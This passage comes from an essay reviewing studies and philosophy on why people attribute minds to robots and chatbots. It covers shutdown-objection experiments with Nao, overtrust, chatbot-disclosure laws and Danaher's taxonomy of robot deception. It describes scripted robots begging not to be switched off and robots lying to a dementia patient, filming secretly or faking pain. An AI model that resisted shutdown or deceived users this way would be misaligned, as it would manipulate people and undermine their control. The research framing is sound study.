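We can't tell from the experiments which cue was responsible, because the greeting, the eye contact, the voice and the emotional reactions all changed together. The mechanical robot also talked about its calibration, which is a kind of disclosure. That can't explain why scores rose in the humanlike sessions, but without it scores might also have risen, though by less, in the mechanical ones. The researchers also ran the two kinds of session as separate experiments instead of randomly assigning people to one or the other. The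 groups' similar starting scores make this less worrying, although in Singapore the people who met the mechanical robot were on average eight years older.

A variation on this experiment could test whether disclosure is decisive by first telling half of iCub's visitors in each kind of session that it has no feelings and that an experimenter triggers its greetings. If those visitors' scores stayed near 42 whether iCub gasped or beeped, the disclosure would be decisive in that setting. If the humanlike session still raised their scores, but to 48 instead of 54, the disclosure would have halved the effect of the cues without being decisive.

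Deeper knowledge of robots may give people some protection against over-attributing minds to them. According to a summary of the project behind the iCub studies on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results, people with long exposure to robots, such as roboticists, are less likely to describe them in mental terms. However, people who already think about machines mechanically may be more likely to become roboticists, and a notice can't give an owner years of experience.

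### What the robot does and what it is for

People may also see a mind in a robot because of its role. In *Task sharing with the humanoid robot iCub* (Navare, Kompatsiari and colleagues, 2022), people and iCub took complementary roles in tracking and detecting targets. Afterwards, people were more likely than before to see iCub as an intentional agent.

What people are told about a robot can increase mind attribution as well as reduce it. Abubshait, Pérez-Osorio and colleagues (2021) had everyone sort colours with the robot iCub in the same way, but told one group that they were collaborating with it and the other that they were doing the task for themselves. The group told they were collaborating was more likely to describe iCub in mental terms afterwards. Introducing a robot as a new companion in a care home could therefore weaken the effect of a label saying that it is a machine.

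Autonomy is another part of function, and researchers often vary it by description alone. *I, Robot* mentions a study in which people watched two digital characters have an emotional conversation. People found the characters eeriest if they thought the characters were autonomous artificial intelligences, rather than scripted or controlled by humans. Eeriness is not a measure of mind attribution, but the result suggests that an accurate label can make a machine more unsettling. Someone told that no human is involved may conclude that the machine itself produced the apparent emotion.

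In Złotowski's experiments, people anthropomorphised a robot more when it seemed emotional, but not when it seemed intelligent. If that holds generally, a robot that sighs is more likely to mislead its owner than one that plays chess well. This is a problem for transparency rules that focus on explaining a robot's decisions, because those explanations may not counter the effect of its emotional behaviour.

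These comparisons leave largely untested the memory of shared events, which Prescott expects to strengthen bonds with companion robots. Wallkötter and colleagues listed memory among their social cues, but the only difference was that one Nao robot said it really enjoyed the game and the other gave the player's number. Neither remark is similar to reminding an owner of a birthday they spent with the robot.

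*A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots* (Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot whose behaviour stays the same while a language model explains it in terms of mental states, goals or mechanisms. This platform could help researchers separate the effects of a robot's behaviour from those of the words people hear about it. They could use it to test whether the everyday names on R5's display made people more willing to say that R5 was thinking.

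### Suspiciously generous robots

People sometimes turn down an offer because it is too generous. If a stranger offers you a cookie and two dollars to eat it, you may wonder what is wrong with the cookie. Psychologists call such imagined drawbacks phantom costs. They are relevant to whether people attribute a mind to a robot, because people who suspect a robot of a hidden motive seem to be treating it as having motives.

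In *Too good to be true* (Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck, 2024), either a human or the robot Nao offered people a cookie, with or without two dollars. People were less likely to accept when the offer included money, even from Nao, but overall they accepted more offers from Nao than from the human. Knowing that Nao was a robot may have made people less suspicious, but it didn't remove their suspicion. Nao also looks very different from a person, so its appearance may have contributed to the difference.

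A later experiment comes closer to separating the effect of appearance from the effect of labels. In Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, 664 Americans imagined looking for parking and being offered a free space, in some cases with an extra $10. The offer came from one of five robots or from a man, the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro. The robots ranged from Jibo, which looks almost nothing like a person, to Geminoid, an android copy of Ishiguro photographed in the same pose as him.

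Appearance affected suspicion. Participants were about equally suspicious of Jibo, Nao and the two other less humanlike robots, and more suspicious of Geminoid. They were more suspicious still of Ishiguro himself, with an average of 4.79 out of 7 compared with 4.08 for Geminoid. The two looked alike, but participants could tell them apart and rated Ishiguro as much more alive, so the gap could come from his being human or from the remaining differences in appearance. The agent's behavior mattered more than its appearance or whether it was human, as adding the $10 raised average suspicion from 3.10 to 4.55.

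The participants also explained the offer in their own words, and here the category, human or robot, mattered most. They gave far more mental explanations for Ishiguro than for any robot, but no more for Geminoid, the android that looks almost exactly like him, than for Jibo. They did give more mental explanations when a robot added the $10 than when it offered only the space, which a parking robot might do and which they more often explained mechanically.

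This suspicion isn't necessarily over-attribution. In earlier studies, some people suspected a possible human controller rather than the robot itself. In the parking study, Lebrun and colleagues asked anyone who imagined such a controller to rate that person too, and suspicion of the controller rose almost one for one with suspicion of the robot and its offer. They also summarise another of their studies, in which a robot or human was selling a car at a steep discount. Describing the seller as autonomous increased suspicion of both the seller and its manager. A buyer who suspects the manager has correctly noticed that somebody else may have a motive for what the robot says, without crediting the robot with a mind.

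## Does knowing it is a machine change how people treat it?

A transparency rule is meant to change how people act as well as what they believe. The owner of the sad robot puppy loses money when she pays for its subscription, whatever she would say about its feelings on a questionnaire. If knowing that a robot is a machine were enough to make people treat it as one, the effect should be clearest with robots that nobody mistakes for living things.

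### Attachment to plainly mechanical robots

Prescott and Robillard cite evidence that owners become attached to their robot vacuum cleaners, and soldiers to their bomb-disposal robots, although neither kind of robot was designed to be sociable. They also mention a ceremony that a Buddhist temple in Japan held in 2015 for Aibo robot dogs before they were dismantled. Priests in Japan routinely hold similar ceremonies for dead pets.

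In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) collect reactions to other robots. After vandals destroyed hitchBOT, a talking robot that hitchhiked, people on Twitter used words like "killing" and "murdered". Carter and colleagues compared tweets about dead celebrities and animals with tweets about robots that had stopped working, including the Mars rover Opportunity, and found the language often similar. Most people addressed the robots as "you" or called them "he" or "she". Robot owners interviewed by Kamino and colleagues called repairs "treatment" and "hospitalization", and some companies offered funerals for robots they could not fix.

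Words like these are weak evidence of what people believe, since we also say that a phone has died. A soldier who grieves for a bomb-disposal robot may be grieving for something that kept his unit safe. But all of these people already knew they were talking about a machine. Someone who posts about mourning a Mars rover knows that engineers built it, so a label saying that it is a machine would not have changed her post.

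This is what Bryson would expect, but it also means a seller can profit from the bond without anyone being mistaken about the robot. An owner may pay to repair an old robot for the same reason she would repair her grandfather's watch.

Oberlender and Erel ran an experiment with an industrial robot arm, which looks nothing like a person or an animal. They had 40 students each sort screws in front of it for about two minutes while it leaned in, nodded and appeared to look over the screws. A researcher explained that the arm was collecting data to learn how to sort, and later asked the student to press its power switch so that it wouldn't overheat. For half the students, all the motors cut out at once, as they normally do when a robot shuts down. For the others, the arm slowly folded in on itself before the motors cut out.

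Of the 20 students who saw the ordinary shutdown, 17 described it in negative terms such as "dying" or "lifeless", and 11 described a bad reaction of their own. One called it tragic. Of the 20 who saw the arm fold up, 17 described it neutrally, often as going to sleep.

The researchers conclude that every student anthropomorphised the shutdown, but they seem to have counted too broadly. Their examples include "It gently returned to its place" and "I thought it broke down for a moment", which a person could also say about a garage door without thinking it had a mind. The arm had also spent two minutes acting as if the sorting interested it, so the students could have been responding to more than the shutdown.

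Students who saw the folding movement also rated the arm as more animate (3.09 against 2.68 out of 5) and more intelligent (3.61 against 3.05). A designer who wants to spare users an unpleasant moment might therefore choose a shutdown that makes the machine seem more alive.

### A robot that asks to stay on

Researchers often measure how people treat a robot by how reluctant they are to switch it off. In a 2007 experiment by Bartneck and colleagues, people played a game with the robot iCat and then had to switch it off, after hearing that this would erase its memories and personality. Everyone switched it off, but they hesitated about three times as long if the robot had been intelligent and agreeable during the game.

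In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when a robot objects to being switched off. Each of 85 people, almost all students, spent about ten minutes with the robot Nao, planning a week and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. With some, Nao was sociable and said that its birthday was coming up and that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself. With others, it only recorded their answers and moved on.

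An experimenter showed every participant the robot Nao's on/off button at the start. At the end, a voice over a loudspeaker told them they could switch Nao off if they liked. For about half of them, Nao then called out "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared.

Of the 43 people who heard this, 13 left Nao on. Only 1 of the 42 who heard no objection did. Whether Nao had been sociable earlier made no significant difference to this choice, but it did affect how long people waited before switching the robot off:

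| Average hesitation | Nao stayed silent | Nao objected |
|---|---|---|
| After a sociable conversation | 5.1 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| After a task-focused conversation | 4.3 seconds | 14.4 seconds |

People hesitated longest when the task-focused Nao objected, although the researchers had predicted the longest delay for the sociable Nao that objected. This result doesn't fit the idea that hesitation simply reflects how much of a mind people saw in the robot. The researchers suggest that an emotional outburst clashed with people's impression of the task-focused robot, so they needed time to make sense of it. A few very slow people may also have raised the average for this group, because its times varied widely.

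Some of the 13 people who left Nao on said they felt sorry for it, or that it didn't want them to switch it off. Others gave reasons that don't involve attributing a mind to it: they had a free choice, they wondered whether it would carry on talking, or they were afraid of doing something wrong. So we can't assume all 13 believed Nao was scared. Of the 43 people who heard the plea, the other 30 tried to switch it off anyway.

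These participants knew that Nao was a machine with an off button, but the researchers told them the study was testing a new algorithm. In fact, an experimenter in another room was choosing Nao's actions from a script. The result therefore shows that a plea can affect people who know a robot is a machine, but not whether it would still have affected these participants if they had known that a psychologist wrote it.

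Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, nearly repeated the experiment in Hungary. Their 106 students switched Nao on themselves, guided it across a board or planned a route with it, and had instructions to switch it off at the end. As they were about to, Nao said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." Of the 106 students, 35 (33%) left it on.

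That figure is similar to the German one, and these students were going against an explicit instruction. But the figure includes people who told the experimenter they didn't know what to do, and everyone switched Nao off in the end. Every student heard the plea, so we can't tell how many would have hesitated without it.

Students who felt more tense about the plea or less comfortable with the robot were more likely to leave it on. Őrsi and colleagues note that the plea may have shocked the students, or that they may have obeyed a robot that seemed frightened. The researchers expect people who know more about how a robot works to be less likely to credit it with conscious intentions, but they did not test this.

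A robot's protests may affect how people treat it more than a humanlike body does. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues had people give commands to a small robot that objected to one of the commands. Initial results indicated that people did not behave significantly differently when the robot was humanoid.

In a 2012 study by Kahn and colleagues, 90 children aged 9, 12 or 15 spent about 15 minutes with the robot Robovie before an experimenter interrupted its turn in a game and put it in a closet, over its objections. In interviews afterwards, most of the children said that Robovie had feelings, could be a friend and deserved fair treatment. But they accepted that people could buy and sell it, and they did not think it should be able to vote or receive pay. The 15-year-olds were less inclined than the younger children to see it as a being with a mind and moral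 claims.

So a child can regard a robot as property and still think that shutting it in a closet hurts its feelings. If Robovie felt nothing, the second belief is over-attribution, the sort of belief that changed in the Dutch experiment when children were told about a robot's limits. But Van Straten and colleagues didn't ask the children about anything like the closet, so we don't know whether hearing about those limits 14 times would have made them more willing to put the robot in one.

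The results differ when robots are compared with people instead of with silent machines. Bartneck and colleagues repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter urges people to give a student stronger and stronger electric shocks, with a robot as the student. Horstmann and colleagues report that everyone went up to the maximum of 450 volts, even though they felt uncomfortable and showed compassion for the robot. In the corresponding experiment with a human student, who was only acting, 40% did. The two experiments took place decades apart, and a robot looks and sounds different from a man. Still, the gap suggests that people who feel for a robot do not protect it as they would protect a person.

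### Why people hesitate to hit a robot

When people hesitate to hit a robot, researchers have often interpreted it as empathy without asking them why they hesitated. Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, asked for those reasons in interviews with 65 people in Glasgow, aged 18 to 83. Each person first spent about ten minutes with the humanoid robot Pepper, which performed some tai chi and helped them make a shopping list. An experimenter then handed them a metal mallet, said that Pepper would break but be easy to repair, and asked them to hit it hard on the head once. She stopped them when they stood up to do it.

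Only three people refused, and 44 got up without protesting. However, 37 people said they hadn't wanted to hit Pepper but thought the experiment required it.

The reasons for hesitating were just as mixed. Twenty-five people worried about breaking something expensive, 19 thought it wasteful, and 13 were confused about what the experimenter expected. One said that smashing a toaster would bother him too, because of all the work engineers had put into it. Others were concerned about Pepper itself. Nine felt the robot was at an unfair disadvantage, like a child or a puppy, and 13 worried it might react, for example by screaming or hitting back.

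About half the participants (33) spoke of Pepper as a social presence or as having a gender, emotions or the ability to feel pain. This category is too broad to count as over-attribution, since calling a robot "she" is very different from thinking that a mallet would hurt it. Only 16 described any connection with Pepper, and one of them compared that connection to his bond with his car.

The most relevant group is the 24 people who felt torn. They said they knew that Pepper was just a machine, but the request still upset them or made them anxious. One was relieved not to have to do it, then wondered why it had seemed any different from smashing a computer. Telling these people that Pepper was a machine would have given them no new information, and knowing it did not settle how they felt.

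### How helping a robot can make it seem to feel

How people treat a robot can also affect what they believe about it. Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, asked 129 people in Japan to imagine that a relative's humanlike housework robot had broken down. Depending on the version of the story, either the reader or the relative repaired the robot or only moved it to the next room. Everyone then rated what the robot was capable of, including feeling pleasure.

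People who imagined repairing the robot themselves rated it as more capable of pleasure than did people who imagined moving it (p = .004). They were also more reluctant to throw it away. When the relative did the work, repairing the robot rather than moving it made no difference to the pleasure rating (p = .87).

Tanibe and colleagues explain this by suggesting that people think of a moral act as involving someone who acts and someone who feels the result. Someone who has been kind to a robot would expect the act to have benefited someone, and the robot is the only candidate. In earlier experiments by Ward and colleagues, people likewise attributed more capacity for pain to a robot after reading that somebody had mistreated it.

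This could matter for companion robots, because their owners charge them, clean them and pick them up when they fall, much like the helper in Tanibe's study. A label the owner read when she opened the box would have to counteract months of caring for the robot. The effect of helping would also explain why a toy that needs care, like the Tamagotchi, can be so compelling without a convincing face or voice.

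But the participants only read a short story. The clear result came from a single question about pleasure, and the effect on the broader scale of experience was not statistically significant (p = .087). Nobody told them that the robot could feel nothing, so we don't know whether the effect would persist if people were told this.

### Relying on a robot too much

Relying on a robot is different from caring about it, and the mistake that leads people to rely on it too much may have nothing to do with feelings. In *Overtrusting robots*, Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues use "overtrust" for cases in which people expect a robot to perform better than it can. They describe an experiment by Robinette and colleagues in which people in a realistic staged emergency tended to follow a guide robot instead of the emergency signs, even though the robot had made mistakes earlier.

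In another experiment, by Salem and colleagues, a robot behaved erratically and then made odd requests. People carried out most of them, including some that involved damaging property or giving away information. They had noticed the faults and considered the robot less reliable and trustworthy, but this did not make them less willing to do what it asked.

People may have acted this way partly because they were in experiments. Someone who follows a robot down a smoky corridor may be trusting the university not to hurt her, and when a researcher's robot asks a guest to do something strange, the guest may assume that the researcher wants it done. Riddoch and Cross's participants stood up with the mallet for much the same reason.

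Telling people that a guide robot is a machine would probably do little to prevent overtrust, and it could make it worse. Őrsi and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sundar and Kim in which people were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine than to a human agent, especially if they thought of machines as secure. A person in a burning building needs to know whether the robot can find the exit. Telling them would also be a capacity disclosure, but about what the robot can do rather than what it can feel. Even this might not prevent overtrust, because participants in Robinette's experiment had already seen the robot make mistakes and still followed it.

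### When someone takes a robot for an animal

Most of the people described so far knew the robot was a machine, but some users don't. Prescott and Robillard mention older adults with cognitive impairment and young children who were confused about whether a social robot was alive. A woman with dementia who takes a robot seal for a real one has made the mistake that status disclosure addresses. She may save food for the seal, or refuse to leave for a hospital appointment because nobody will look after it.

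If a nurse explains that the seal is a machine, the woman may forget by the next day. Hearing it again would then feel like hearing it for the first time, and if the news disappoints her, it may do so every time. A permanent label would help only if she reads it, understands it and connects it with the seal in her lap.

Her family can be told that the seal is a machine instead. A daughter who knows this can cancel a subscription and assure her mother that somebody will look after the seal. This protects the mother's money and perhaps her peace of mind, but it doesn't change her belief. Carers then have to decide whether a comforting mistake is worth correcting, and they can draw little guidance from the experiments with students and schoolchildren.

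### Reminding people that a companion is a chatbot

Governments have started to require companion chatbot services to remind users repeatedly that they are talking to a machine. In New York, for example, these services must tell users at least every three hours that their companion is not a person and has no human feelings.

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, criticised such rules in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. Their article is a commentary that draws on earlier research and reports no experiment with reminders. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* sets out the argument, as does Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, an interview with Campos-Castillo. It has four main steps:

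1. The rules assume that people will become less attached to a chatbot if they remember that it isn't human.
2. Several studies show that people in relationships with chatbots already know this and become strongly attached anyway.
3. Many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and therefore won't judge or tease them. Confiding creates closeness, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment it was meant to weaken.
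4. Some users get real comfort from a chatbot and are also sad that it isn't human. Reminding an isolated person of this could make her feel more alone, and in the most extreme cases it might contribute to suicidal thoughts.

The second step has good support with regard to status. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo had studied users of Replika, a chatbot advertised as an AI companion, and found long-term friendships and romances among people who were fully aware that it was an AI. But like Heider and Simmel's film study, theirs had no comparison group of people who lacked that knowledge, so it can't show whether knowing reduces attachment.

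Users may also know that a chatbot is a machine but know less about its capacities. In *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (Kokal, 2026), Laestadius observes that people can know a chatbot isn't human and still feel that it is a bit sentient. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which Replika users saw their chatbot as a sentient partner with emotional needs and felt obliged to it in return. Such a person would learn nothing new from the first half of New York's reminder, but the second half contradicts something she believes.

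The third step doesn't fit easily with the second. If users already know that the chatbot isn't human, and confide in it for that reason, a reminder gives them no new reason to confide. For attachment to grow, the reminder would have to bring the fact to mind at a moment when it matters. That could happen to a teenager who is about to type something embarrassing and remembers that nobody at school will hear about it, but it is less likely for someone who has talked to Replika every night for a year.

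There is better evidence that confiding and dependence go together. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes people who told a chatbot about their problems, received support and came to depend on it. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot with words like "friend" or "romantic partner". People whose main reason was companionship reported lower well-being, and the link was stronger among those who disclosed a lot about themselves.

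We can't tell from the survey whether confiding in a chatbot makes people unhappy or unhappy people confide more. Respondents with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were also more likely to use the chatbot for companionship, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about these people. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* felt sad about venting to an AI because there seemed to be nobody else. The participant already understood the reason for this sadness, and a pop-up message could plausibly make it worse.

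The risk of distress in the fourth step is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. In the Replika study, some users said they had felt suicidal after their chatbot behaved very differently from what they expected. Laestadius infers that breaking the illusion can be dangerous. But a companion that suddenly becomes erratic seems to have changed or turned against the user, whereas a regular notice in a box at the top of the screen is predictable and need not interrupt the character.

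Laestadius thinks the law should forbid chatbots from lying about what they are, and their makers from being ambiguous about it in advertising. But she objects to repeating the message to people who already know it, regardless of what they are talking about. An expert panel of the American Psychological Association disagrees and encourages developers to build in such notifications.

### What a human label does

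Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, describes an experiment by Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues in which people confided more in a chatbot when they were told it was human. This is the opposite of what we would expect if an honest label made people confide more. Twenty-two adults answered questions from two identical chatbots about subjects such as their health, work and social life. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant.

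People wrote longer answers to Sam and felt they had disclosed more. They also found the conversation with Sam more comforting and rated Sam higher on both agency and experience. This implies that honestly labelling a chatbot makes people open up to it less and see less of a mind in it, which is what lawmakers want a reminder to do.

Most of the participants suspected that Sam was a chatbot too. Laban concludes that the introduction affected them even though they didn't believe it. This counts against the idea that knowledge controls how people respond, and it suggests that wording matters in its own right. Calling a chatbot Sam and giving it a job might undo some of the effect of telling people that it is an AI.

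People rated D12 as slightly friendlier than Sam and expressed stronger emotions to it, but they wrote less to it. Their trust in the two chatbots did not differ significantly. All these differences are uncertain because the study had 22 people, who each had one short conversation with each chatbot.

The experiment also doesn't directly contradict Campos-Castillo. She is concerned with people who seek out a chatbot because they fear what other people would think. The experiment asked personal but fairly neutral questions, such as about goals at work, and few people need a non-human listener to discuss those. Someone with a secret she is ashamed of might well prefer D12.

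More importantly, the experiment compared an AI label with a human one, whereas Replika is already labeled as AI and the law adds a reminder. The pharmacy photographs raised the same problem. Kim and colleagues' study of adolescents is slightly closer because it presented both chatbots as AI, but the chatbots differed in much more than the disclosure.

### How to test a reminder

Campos-Castillo and Laestadius call for research on how to word reminders and when to send them. Laestadius told Kokal that this research is difficult because the people most at risk are using chatbots during an emotional crisis. Researchers can't reproduce such a crisis in a laboratory, and an ethics board might not let them study one. The companies that run the chatbots have the relevant data. She would like them to share it with researchers and commit to publishing the results, whatever they are.

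An experiment with less vulnerable users seems feasible. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers randomly assigned people to spend three weeks either chatting with Replika or doing an activity without AI, and checked daily that they complied. They wanted to know how the chatbot affected people's social lives, and whether those who most wanted company would anthropomorphise it more. They did not test reminders that the chatbot is a machine, but the same design could do so if everyone used the chatbot and only the reminders differed.

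One group might see no messages, a second would be told only that the chatbot isn't human, and a third only that it has no feelings. A fourth group should get a neutral message at the same intervals, such as a suggestion to take a break, because any interruption might annoy people or end a conversation early. Researchers could then compare how much people confide, how attached and distressed they become, and whether they still think the chatbot needs them. If the neutral message upset people as much as the others did, the cause would be the interruption rather than the disclosure.

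## Can people be deceived by a robot they know is a machine?

Someone who knows her robot dog came from a factory may still say it gets lonely when she goes out. If she means it, the dog's behaviour has given her a false belief about what it can feel, but if she is playing along, she has made no mistake. The fourth principle forbids designs that deceive vulnerable users in order to exploit them, so whether it could protect her depends partly on what she believes and on what counts as deception.

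### Does deception require an intention to deceive?

*Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception* (Sorell and Draper, 2017) sets a demanding standard for deception. As Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) summarise it in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, deception is the intentional creation of a false belief, and a robot's design is deceptive only if it misleads people into taking the robot for a real human or animal. On this view, Paro, a furry robot seal that care homes use to calm residents, does not deceive, because it can comfort a woman without anyone intending her to believe that it is a real seal. Collins similarly argues that the developers of animal-like robots are not trying to convince users that the robots are alive.

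By this standard, robots rarely deceive anyone, because people seldom mistake them for living things after more than a brief look. But the standard requires both an intention to deceive and a false belief that the robot is alive, and one could keep the first requirement without the second. The first alone would not excuse the seller of the sad robot puppy in the official commentary, who can be open that it is a robot and still intend its owner to believe that it is sad.

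Sharkey and Sharkey drop both requirements. They focus on the person who holds the false belief. In their view, if she thinks that a robot cares about her, it has deceived her, even if its designers only meant to entertain. They follow the philosopher Sissela Bok, who holds that lying has to be intentional but deception does not. Someone who sincerely passes on false information deceives people without lying to them. Animals can also deceive without intending to. Birds avoid the viceroy butterfly, which is good to eat, because it has the markings of the inedible monarch.

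Their closest parallel to robots is doll therapy for people with dementia. Manufacturers designed the dolls as children's toys, but many people who receive them come to believe they are holding a real baby. They try to feed it, and may even give up their own bed so it can sleep well.

The butterfly is a weaker parallel than the doll. Its markings spread because they fool birds, so fooling birds is in a sense what they are for. Nothing about a toy doll exists to fool an adult, and one could say that the woman with dementia is mistaken rather than deceived. Her belief is false either way, but the choice of word matters for blame, because a toymaker could hardly have foreseen her mistake. A company that gives its robot a sad voice can foresee that some owners will think the robot is sad, even if the company would prefer that they didn't.

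Both sides agree that deception involves a false belief, but Grodzinsky and colleagues don't require one. They count a machine as deceptive if it leads someone to believe "or behave as if" it were a living thing. On that definition, a robot dog deceives an owner who says goodnight to it as a joke, and most social robots deceive most of the people who interact with them. The word would then no longer distinguish people who are wrong about a robot from people who are just enjoying it, so it seems sensible to require a false belief.

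### When is it wrong?

Sorell and Draper argue that deception by a robot is wrong only when the deceiver wants to manipulate someone for the deceiver's own benefit. The philosopher Robert Sparrow took a much stricter view in 2002, arguing that people who imagine a relationship with a robot deceive themselves and so violate a duty to see the world as it is. He also argued that it is unethical to design or make robots that encourage this. Sharkey and Sharkey note that he would presumably say the same about people with dementia, even if looking after a robot seal relieved their distress.

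Sparrow's argument applies only to people who have deceived themselves. An owner who chats to her robot dog, knowing that it understands nothing, sees the world as it is. Prescott and Robillard also view attachment to robots more favorably than Sparrow does, and suggest that people's capacity to care about things that cannot care back may be worth celebrating. This doesn't fully answer Sparrow, since one can admire an owner's kindness and still think she would be better off knowing that the dog does not love her.

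Sharkey and Sharkey judge deception by its likely effects on individuals and society. A show robot that entertains a crowd may do no harm. But an old man who believes his robot cares about him might neglect his friends for it or worry about its welfare. His family might also visit less often because they think it keeps him company. Other harms come from overestimating what a robot understands. A robot that looks after children would have to distinguish a child who has picked up scissors for a craft project from one who is about to poke them into a toaster.

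The old man's family know the robot is a machine, but they mistakenly think it can meet his need for company. A label saying "machine" would not correct that mistake.

Sharkey and Sharkey admit that their fears about children are partly speculative, because it would be unethical to test these fears by leaving babies with robots for long periods. They rely on evidence from children in Romanian orphanages and from the infant monkeys that the psychologist Harry Harlow left with wire or cloth "mothers". In both cases the young lacked proper care, whatever they believed about their carers. This evidence counts against replacing parents with machines, but it shows little about the effects of a false belief.

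Prescott and Robillard object that such worries often assume robots would mostly or entirely replace human contact. They cite research in which robots prompted older people to talk to one another, and a care home study in which the robot dog Aibo eased loneliness about as much as a real dog. The benefits are uncertain too, because a meta-analysis of randomised trials with older adults found no robust effects across studies.

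Their own approach is relational, focusing less on what category a robot belongs to than on how people and robots interact and what comes of it. This brings them closer to Sharkey and Sharkey than the dispute over deception suggests. Both pairs would judge a companion robot by how it affects its owner's life, but they expect different effects.

### What a robot displays and what it hides

The philosopher Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, thinks that the debate has lumped together very different things. He says that a robot deceives when it uses a signal, such as a remark or a gesture, in a way that violates people's normal expectations of such signals, and when this serves some further end of the robot's or of somebody else's. He distinguishes three kinds of deception by what the signal is about:

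- **External state deception** is about the outside world. A medical robot might exaggerate a patient's illness to tempt her into unnecessary treatment.
- **Superficial state deception** is about a capacity or inner state that the robot seems to have but lacks. A robot might cry without being sad.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals a capacity or inner state that the robot does have. A robot might turn its eyes away from someone while a hidden camera goes on filming her.

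Danaher finds nothing distinctive about the first kind, because a lie that would be wrong for a doctor to tell would also be wrong for a robot to tell. Critics of social robots usually have the second kind in mind, but he claims that a robot that cries or seems to love its owner is usually not deceiving her.

Danaher starts from how we know about other people's feelings. His partner cannot look inside his mind, so she has to judge whether he loves her by what he says and does. He thinks that if this is good enough evidence about him, the same behaviour should be good enough evidence about a robot, and that it would be arbitrary to dismiss it because the robot has no living tissue or no brain. He calls this view ethical behaviourism. It concerns what people are justified in believing, and leaves open whether the robot feels anything.

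Ethical behaviourism requires the robot's behaviour to be consistent and complete, so it may excuse fewer actual products than it first seems to. Painted eyes don't justify believing that a robot can see, because the robot cannot describe what anyone is wearing or follow them around the room with its gaze. A robot that is affectionate at some times and acts against its owner's interests at others may be a false friend. The sad robot puppy would probably not meet this requirement if it became sad only when a subscription ran out.

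Danaher's view also faces an objection about where behaviour comes from. Tears are evidence of sadness partly because sadness often causes them. Nao says that it is afraid of the dark because a researcher wrote the line, and anyone who knows this has a reason to discount it. That reason does not depend on the robot lacking living tissue or a brain. Even if Danaher is right, a justified belief can be false, so an owner could be reasonable by his standard and still over-attribute a mind to a robot.

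Danaher takes hidden state deception most seriously because it can amount to betrayal. He relies on the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as buying something in a shop, and thick ones, such as friendship. Thick relations rest on shared memories and a sense of belonging, and they bring duties of loyalty. Danaher thinks a robot can enter such a relation by sharing its owner's life, especially if the manufacturer sells it as a companion. He considers it worse for such a robot to secretly record its owner for somebody else than for an ordinary device to do so.

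As he acknowledges, this argument depends on the previous one, because if the robot's friendship was fake from the start, there was no thick relation to betray. But people who reject ethical behaviourism can still condemn the recording. They can say that the company invaded the owner's privacy and took advantage of her trust, without assuming that the robot owed her anything.

Hidden cameras are the clearest example of how a robot can deceive someone who knows it is a machine. When the robot looks away, she may wrongly believe that it has stopped watching her, even if she is certain that it has no feelings. To correct that belief, someone would have to tell her about the camera.

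### How people judge the three kinds

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, asked 498 people online to judge Danaher's three kinds of deception. Each participant read a story about one kind. In the first story, Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, asks when her husband will be home. He died about three years ago, but her robot assistant says he will be back soon. In the second, Alex rents a holiday house and doesn't know its cleaning robot is filming. In the third, a robot helping a shop employee, Anita, carry a couch says it will be sore tomorrow, although it cannot feel anything. Anita is concerned, tells it to stop and gets another worker to help.

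| | Lie to Maria (external) | Secret filming (hidden) | Complaint of soreness (superficial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average approval (−100 to 100) | 22.7 | −74.6 | −39.3 |
| Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | 62.4 | 78.3 | 60.4 |
| Called it deceptive | 55% | 73% | 55% |
| Were not sure | 22% | 20% | 23% |

Participants agreed with Danaher that the hidden state deception was the worst. But a majority also called the complaint of soreness deceptive, and about as many said the same of the lie to Maria. Rosero and colleagues had predicted that more people would be unsure about the complaint, because researchers disagree about such cases, but they found no significant difference.

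On average, people approved of the lie but disapproved of the complaint, although they thought the two were about equally deceptive. The robot's apparent purpose may explain the difference. Of those who read about Maria, 58% gave a common justification for the lie, either that it spared her feelings or that it prevented harm. Only 27% gave a common justification for the complaint, nearly always that the robot was trying to bond with its co-workers. The complaint also made more work for another person, who had to carry the couch.

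The study had only one story of each kind, and the stories differed in many other ways. For example, secretly filming a guest is a serious invasion of privacy whoever does it. We can't tell whether people would condemn a robot that hid something trivial, or forgive one that faked cheerfulness to encourage a patient. The participants were also onlookers who already knew the facts, so their answers show what they call deception but don't show whether they would have believed the robot in Anita's place.

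Readers of the three stories also blamed different people. Of the 161 who read about the filming, 111 named the owner or manager of the house as another deceiver. For each of the other two stories, about three-quarters of readers named nobody besides the robot. Somebody must have programmed the shop robot to complain of soreness, but few readers accused that person of deceiving Anita. This is close to the misplaced blame that Bryson feared.

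### Dolls, actors and puppets

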